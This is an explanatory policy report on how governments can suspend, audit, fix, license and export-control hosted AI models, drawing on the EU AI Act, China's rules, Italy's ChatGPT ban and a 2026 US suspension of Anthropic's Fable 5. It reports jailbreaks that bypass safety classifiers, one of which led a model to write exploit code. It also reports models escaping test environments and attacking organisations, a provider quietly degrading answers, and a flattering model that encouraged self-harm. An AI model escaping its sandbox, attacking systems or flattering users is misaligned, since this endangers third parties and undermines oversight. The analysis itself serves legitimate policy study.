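# Government powers over hosted AI services: directives, audits, access tiers, export rules and procurement

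## How hosted AI services work and where governments can intervene

Most leading AI models are hosted, meaning they run on servers that their provider controls and people use them over the internet without receiving a copy. The main models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work this way. A government that can give orders to the provider, or to a company the provider depends on, can therefore change or stop the service for every user at once. It can do so with legal orders, such as export controls, or with softer means, such as purchasing contracts and agreements that let officials test a model before release.

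The provider controls a hosted model because it holds the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes these as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and only requests and replies pass between the provider and the user. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Either kind may be a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

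### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding app to find a mistake in a piece of software. The app sends the question, along with the relevant files and earlier messages, to the AI company's API (application programming interface), which other software uses to send requests to a hosted model and receive its replies. A key or sign-in identifies the account but not the person typing, and the app's maker may have thousands of users who have never dealt with the AI company.

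The request then goes through a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic runs these checks on every request to its Fable models, the most capable ones it sells to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything that goes into the model, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request about attack software or sensitive biology goes to a weaker Claude model, and the app notifies the user. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model.

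If the request passes, the model computes its reply on chips in a data centre, and the classifier can still block the reply while it is being sent. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the API then returns a refusal to outside software, usually with a category such as cyber or biology. Developers who want the weaker model to take over must ask for that in each request. If they have, and the block comes partway through a reply, the user keeps the part already received and the weaker model continues from there.

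Classifiers miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and its seriousness depends on what it unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get answers that were probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a single dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Minor jailbreaks exist because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. Widening that margin stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so an official who learns of one needs to know which kind it is.

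### Who controls each step

The AI company holds the weights, trains the classifiers and decides who may have an account, but other companies own most of the hardware. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has signed further deals with SpaceX, according to its share prospectus as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's models run on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as on processors from Nvidia and AMD.

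Some cloud providers also resell the model, and the division of labour then depends on how the customer signed up. *Build AI agents that scale*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), compares three ways of buying Claude.

| Route | Who signs the customer in | Who runs the model | Who sends the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | AWS |
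| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |

On Bedrock, AWS can suspend a customer by itself, and Anthropic needs AWS's help to withdraw a model.

The same split determines who holds the logs. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and the replies to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and possible human review. AWS said this was because some patterns of misuse do not show in a single exchange. Data from every earlier Bedrock model had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), and one German practitioner called the new rule a "deal breaker". According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now stores Fable 5 traffic itself for up to 30 days, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it does not share the records with Anthropic. Some large customers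 are exempt until the end of 2026. An investigator seeking a Bedrock customer's records could have gone to Anthropic in June but would now have to go to AWS. The cloud provider can also make logging a condition of use. AWS tells customers that Bedrock rejects requests to a model that requires retention if their account has retention switched off.

The remaining companies never handle the request. A chip supplier can limit future capacity, but chips already in a data centre keep working whatever their maker decides. A payment firm collects subscription fees. Apple and Google decide whether their app stores carry the mobile app, but a user who loses the app can usually open the website instead.

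### Hosted and open-weight models

Hosted and open-weight models differ most clearly when something goes wrong after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model library Hugging Face. A library can make a model harder to get by no longer offering it, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

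A provider can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign users of two models, the company withdrew both for everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein recounts. On Bedrock, it did this by asking AWS to revoke access. Fixes take longer to reach every platform. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in its own apps and API on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

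Central control can also be hidden from users. Fable 5 came with a safeguard that made the model less helpful, without notice, on requests about building frontier language models. After what Willison, a software developer and blogger, called a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and began openly passing such requests to a weaker model instead. A government could in principle ask for a similar hidden change, and most users would have no older copy of the model for comparison.

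Whoever runs an open-weight model controls it. Casper and colleagues note that they can switch off any external filter and remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). There is no central point where anyone could log use or check identities. A developer can both host a model and release its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai can guard the service it hosts itself, but those protections no longer apply once somebody runs the weights on their own machines, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. Hosted models can also be unsafe. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their makers can still fix the vulnerabilities.

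Most of the useful decisions about open weights come before publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to judge a release by both the model itself and what malicious users could turn it into. It also asks them to check periodically whether small increases in risk over successive releases have added up to a large one.

### The instruments

An access tier is a level of service with its own safeguards and its own rules on who may use it. For example, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, offered to the public with strong safeguards and to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines an audit as a formal review of whether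 an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or somebody misused it.

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS normally makes public rules, but it can send one company a private "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters earlier to block sales of advanced chips to China.

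The speeds in the table are rough estimates based on how the services work, and a statute could set different ones.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it acts | How narrowly it can aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension order | AI company | Hours | One model; a group of users only if the company can tell them apart |
| Mandated fix | AI company | Days to weeks, while engineers build and test it | One behaviour, with some harmless requests caught as well |
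| Test before release | AI company | Before launch, which it may delay | One model or one dangerous capability |
| Audit | AI company, or a cloud that runs the model | Weeks to months | One company, system or procedure |
| Logging and incident reports | Whoever runs the model | Logs build up continuously; reports follow the event | One model or one type of incident |
| Access tier | AI company and its customers | Hours to close; longer to vet new users | Single organisations or people |
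| Export licence | AI company and anyone else who exports the item | At once by letter; months by public rule | One item, destination or nationality |
| Purchasing term | Companies that sell to the government | At signing or renewal; sooner if an agency stops using the product | One supplier or contract |
| Order to an intermediary | Cloud host, payment firm, app store or other go-between | Hours for a cloud cut-off; months or years for chip supply | Usually a whole company, app or account |

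Some of these interventions can rest on voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others have signed the European Union's non-binding Code of Practice, which commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic has also promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

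### Powers over the company, its suppliers and its customers

Orders to the AI company can be the most precise, because only the company can retrain a classifier or change the model, but their precision is still limited. A classifier that Anthropic retrained in June 2026, working with US officials, stopped a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Targeting particular people is harder. Anthropic cut off everyone in response to an order that covered only foreigners, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A know-your-customer check, in which a provider verifies who a customer is before or during service, would narrow the effect of such an order, but only if the provider had already run it.

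Suppliers can be useful to a government when the AI company refuses to cooperate or is in another country. But their tools are less precise, and the AI company may have prepared to lose a supplier. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work over different clouds and chips, partly to depend less on any single supplier, so an order to one cloud company might reduce the service without ending it. Anthropic is also arranging to lease data centres for its own use, which partners will run, and this would give governments different firms to approach. Suppliers also have their own interests. Forlini lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, so a cloud company that has to act against a model may be acting against a rival or its own investment.

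Governments can also act on a provider's customers. A government can restrict who may use a model, set conditions for its own agencies, or, as a large buyer, switch to another supplier. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a clash over military use of Claude, Fortune (2026) reported. A supply-chain-risk designation, a US government finding that a supplier's product endangers federal systems, goes further by excluding that product from covered government work. Both steps leave the model available to the public, but they put pressure on the supplier through lost revenue and may lead other customers to consider leaving.

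### Five views and five disputed questions

People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about which instruments governments should use. Some want new laws that let regulators inspect, correct and halt models under set procedures. Others would rely on existing national security powers, which can take effect immediately. A third group prefers tests, audits and commitments that companies accept voluntarily. A fourth would rely on cloud hosts, payment firms and app stores, which can reach providers that officials cannot. The most sceptical want government powers to stay few and narrow, because officials could misuse a power meant for stopping dangerous models.

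Much of the disagreement is about five questions. Does existing export law cover the remote use of a model whose weights never leave the provider's servers? Can providers limit a model to approved users? Can officials judge a model's risk from tests, logs and audits? Do restrictions reduce risk or move it to other models? Does government purchasing improve oversight or punish companies that disagree with the government?

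## The case for laws that let regulators inspect, correct and halt models

Supporters of new laws expect that a government worried about a hosted model will try to stop it even without a law written for that purpose. Officials will then use whatever power they have, and the company cannot know in advance what counts as dangerous, what evidence officials need or how to get its service back. Rozenshtein made this complaint about the US order of June 2026, calling the letter behind it "standardless" and arguing that Congress should set standards and a process. Under such a law, a regulator could still halt a deployment, but it would have to apply published criteria, show its evidence, give reasons and answer an appeal.

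Two days before that order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models in *Policy on the AI Exponential* with cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if they are badly designed or made. He wants mandatory tests for the most powerful models, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. He writes that the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for good rules, so Anthropic supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He now thinks disclosure is not enough, mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations.

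### Proposals for blocking and licensing

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which shows what such a law might contain. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

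1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards running.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent misuse, the framework suggests making the agency go to court for any remedy. If catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act before going to court, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

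Another suggested safeguard would let the agency act only on the four grounds, never on its own view of the risk. This would make it hard for officials to punish a company they dislike, but it would also leave them unable to act if they had good reason to fear a model that a qualified evaluator had passed. The decision to intervene would then depend almost entirely on the evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist and that companies might seek out lenient reviewers. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

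AI companies disagree about the power to block deployments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, the evaluator cannot block a deployment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds weaken that charge because they exempt small developers, but a large newcomer would still have to pass tests that established companies had helped design.

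Academic proposals go back further. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for safety standards, for registration and reporting to show regulators what companies are building, and for enforcement that might include a licence to deploy a model. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, an option Amodei's essay also allows.

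A licence and a blocking power differ most when the regulator is slow. A company that needs a licence must wait for the regulator to approve each release, so an understaffed office delays even the safe ones. If the regulator can only block, the company may release a model and keep offering it until the regulator acts, so understaffing lets dangerous models through. Anthropic's framework and the European Union's AI Act both rely on blocking powers.

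### The EU AI Act

The AI Act already gives one regulator most of the powers that Amodei wants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) through its AI Office. The Commission's powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

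The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. This power matters because training compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from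 theft.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance. If this evidence is insufficient, or if the office's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model directly. It can appoint outside experts and require access through the API or to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, at the extreme, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall would have much the same effect, since in both cases the provider would stop serving it in the EU.

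The Commission can also settle. Before requiring measures, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often change their conduct without a formal finding against them. Settlement could suit AI well, since the company usually knows better than the regulator which fix will work. The danger is that the Commission accepts vague promises.

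Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties, giving a misleading answer, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission may impose much smaller fines in practice. Its recent €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, was less than 0.3% of turnover on Christoph's figures.

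The Act also has the procedural protections that supporters of legislation want. The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company facing a restriction must be given reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the company promptly afterwards.

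### How the EU has used its powers

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Greece's copyright organisation, OPI, notes that a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028. The amendment did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

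The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright.

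In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model library Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough and sent them formal questions (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). By 6 December the Commission had not yet used its powers to restrict a model or fine a provider. It was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

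Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. But it also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as use, and people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so. If the exemption applies, the EU will have strong powers over the service that customers use but weak powers over models still in the laboratory, where the most capable ones spend their first months.

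The AI Office is also small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That could carry serious political risks, since most of those companies are American and President Trump responded to the Google fine by accusing the EU of "robbing" US firms.

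### China's filing system and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

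China's tests are unusually specific. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. On a sample of 1,000 or more, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones, which discourages providers from passing by making the model refuse everything. Western regulators could likewise set both a minimum for safety and a maximum for needless refusals. But many of the listed risks are political, and the Measures require output to uphold "core socialist values", so the tests that can stop a dangerous model also let the state censor it. The rules exempt models that companies develop or use only internally, so China has the same gap as the EU.

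Regulators can act quickly under existing law, as Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did in 2023. On 20 March a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It relied on the EU's general privacy law, which was five years old and contained nothing specific to chatbots. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

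On 11 April the Garante published conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, offer ways to correct or delete false statements about them, and ask users their age. It met enough of these conditions to restore access on 28 April and had until the end of September to build a stronger age check. The company's engineers could work from the published list, and the service was back four weeks after it went offline.

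However, the suspension briefly disrupted work, and some users got round it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks increased.

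Court review took much longer. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, an amount the company said was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, almost three years after ChatGPT had returned. A company that loses its service for a month gets little from an appeal that takes years, so a law that lets regulators halt models also needs to provide for a court that can rule within days.

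### Orders to repair a model

A regulator that can only allow or forbid a service will often do too little or too much. In two other US industries, an authority can instead order a specific repair.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The directive identifies the affected aircraft, the required inspection or repair, and the deadline. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft that does not comply. An airline can propose a different repair if it shows that the alternative is equally safe. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day, approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and let each aircraft return to service once it passed.

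A directive for AI would be easier to carry out than one for aircraft, because a provider can change a hosted model once for everyone, apart from copies that cloud companies run, whereas hundreds of airlines may have to repair their own planes. Checking the fix would be much harder than checking that a bolt is tight, because a classifier that stops a known jailbreak may miss a reworded version of it. The directive would need a test set that the company has not seen, with a required success rate and, as in China, a limit on harmless requests refused. It would also need a register of model versions, so that the regulator knows which ones share the fault and can tell if the provider later undoes the fix. The regulator would need its own engineers rather than rely on the company's. The FAA had left much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX 8 to Boeing's employees before two crashes of the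 aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Cybersecurity law offers a faster but narrower precedent. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies when it knows of or reasonably suspects a serious threat. On 31 January 2024 it gave them about two days to disconnect Ivanti remote-access products that hackers were exploiting. Before reconnecting a product, an agency had to reset it, update its software and replace passwords and certificates that the hackers might have stolen. The directive bound only the agencies, not Ivanti or its private customers, although many companies follow CISA's advice voluntarily.

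CISA could probably direct agencies in the same way to stop using a faulty AI model, as long as the agencies keep a list of where they use it, including inside other suppliers' products. Congress would have to pass a new law to make the provider repair the model for the public. Until then, a directive to agencies could put only commercial pressure on the provider.

### The blocked Senate bill

No US federal law gives regulators the power to inspect, correct and halt AI models, though some states require companies to report serious incidents. Senators have proposed several such laws, including a bill in the previous Congress to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Later bills differ in who would examine models and what would happen after the examination.

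| Bill | Duty before release | Power over the release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley, 2025 | Take part in Energy Department tests | No release without taking part | At least $1 million a day |
| Warner, July 2026 | Give the National Security Agency the weights 21 days ahead | None; the agency offers guidance | At least $100,000 a day |
| Warner and Schatz, September 2026 | Give a new AI Safety Board access 45 days ahead and adopt a safety plan | Board sets enforceable standards | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |

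The details of the Hawley bill come from LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Those of Warner's July bill come from PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) and the law firm King & Spalding, which described the bill as a mandatory checkpoint without a licensing regime. The September bill would also require developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

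On 29 September 2026 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the September bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal law must deal with the growing number of state AI laws. In response to those who favour self-regulation, Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market launches in history would put safety before their share price.

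Cruz's first objection should be possible to meet. One version of Anthropic's framework already requires an agency to persuade a court before it can restrict a model, and Warner could add a similar requirement. State laws are a more serious obstacle. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Anthropic would accept overriding them only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and only on matters that the federal law covers. Two weeks after the draft became public, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

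Cruz's objection blocked the shortcut, but the bill can still go through a committee or return to the Senate floor. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), and Schatz wanted Congress to take up the issue in the session after the election. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

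### Whether statutes are too slow

Amodei raises this objection himself, writing that Congress can take several years to act and that in that time AI can go from a toy to a system that does the work of a country of geniuses. The EU's record supports his point. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules while ChatGPT was becoming popular, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them more than five years after the proposal.

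Regulators can act under an existing law much faster than a legislature can pass a new one. The Garante acted within ten days of the ChatGPT bug and the FAA within a day of the Boeing accident, because both already had general powers over dangers nobody had specifically foreseen. A legislature that tries to list every dangerous ability in advance will probably miss the next one. It can avoid this by defining the kinds of harm in the statute and leaving a regulator to set and update the tests and thresholds. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, and Anthropic's framework calls for a review of its thresholds at least once a year.

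Careful procedure takes time even with a law in place. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and issued a fine two years later. Four months after gaining its powers over AI models, it was still reading the answers to its questions about break-ins that came to light in July. That pace may be fast enough for a fine, but it is too slow to stop a model that is helping somebody attack a hospital. A statute therefore needs a separate emergency track, such as the temporary order in Anthropic's framework, which takes effect at once and expires unless a court confirms it. Congress has not created one for AI, so US officials who want to stop a model within hours have to rely on powers meant for other purposes.

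## The case for using existing national security powers

The Trump administration used an existing national security power against Anthropic in June 2026, and its officials maintain that they were right to. They argue that a model can give the public a dangerous ability on the day of its release, and that somebody may find a way past its safeguards within a week. Congress has passed no law for that situation, so they think officials who already hold a power that takes effect the same day should use it, and general rules can follow.

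David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, defended the order on X the day after it was issued. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious, and that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of his account is second-hand.

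Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, gave a broader reason in his letter to Amodei. He cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that CIA Director John Ratcliffe had compared the most advanced models with nuclear weapons.

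Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the procedure at a House hearing on 14 July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

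Suspending a hosted model without good cause also does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running, which supports this view. The provider can switch a suspended model back on, as Anthropic did the day after the controls ended. But a foreign intelligence service with access to a dangerous model may use it to find software flaws and write attacks, which it will still have after losing access. Needless suspensions still do harm by cutting off security staff who use the model to repair the same flaws, and customers who expect more suspensions may stop relying on American models.

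### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing its published lists of controlled items, destinations and buyers, which can take months. Lutnick relied partly on 15 CFR 744.22(b), a BIS regulation covering military intelligence. It allows BIS to tell a company "by specific notice" that it needs a licence for specific exports because the item might reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or certain other countries.

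Once the company receives the letter, it cannot claim ignorance if it exports the item without a licence. Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these rules, carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS does not have to publish the letter, so investors and customers may first learn of it from the company's securities filings.

Kessler told the House that the departments of State, Defense and Energy do not have to sign off on the letter. BIS can therefore cut off all of a product's foreign users on its own, and the letter needs no end date. A company that wants to resume exports can apply for a licence, but those three departments review the application even if it covers only one user.

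BIS had used these letters before to restrict chip sales to China. According to the hardware site Gamers Nexus, the government blocked exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips with immediate effect in August 2022, and the public learned of it from a securities filing. The restriction served as a stopgap until BIS published a general rule on advanced chips that October.

In April 2025 BIS used letters to restrict exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Officials told Nvidia that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future", and the company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). A month later BIS sent letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which make chip-design software. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called this a novel use of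 such letters because they treated all of China as an unacceptable risk instead of naming particular buyers.

BIS withdrew the software letters on 2 July 2025, less than six weeks after sending them (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025). It also relaxed its approach to the H20, and HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement* links that change to a trade deal. Officials can apparently impose a restriction for security reasons and then ease it as part of a trade negotiation.

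A letter about chips stops future shipments but lets customers keep the chips they have, while a letter about a hosted model can cut off existing users the same day. The Anthropic letter also reached much further than the earlier ones. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule, which is tied to specific countries, to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers remote use of a model.

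### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and US officials knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped the company test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Another source, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said only that the government had not objected.

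On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon may not have tested the model entirely on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, and a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks.

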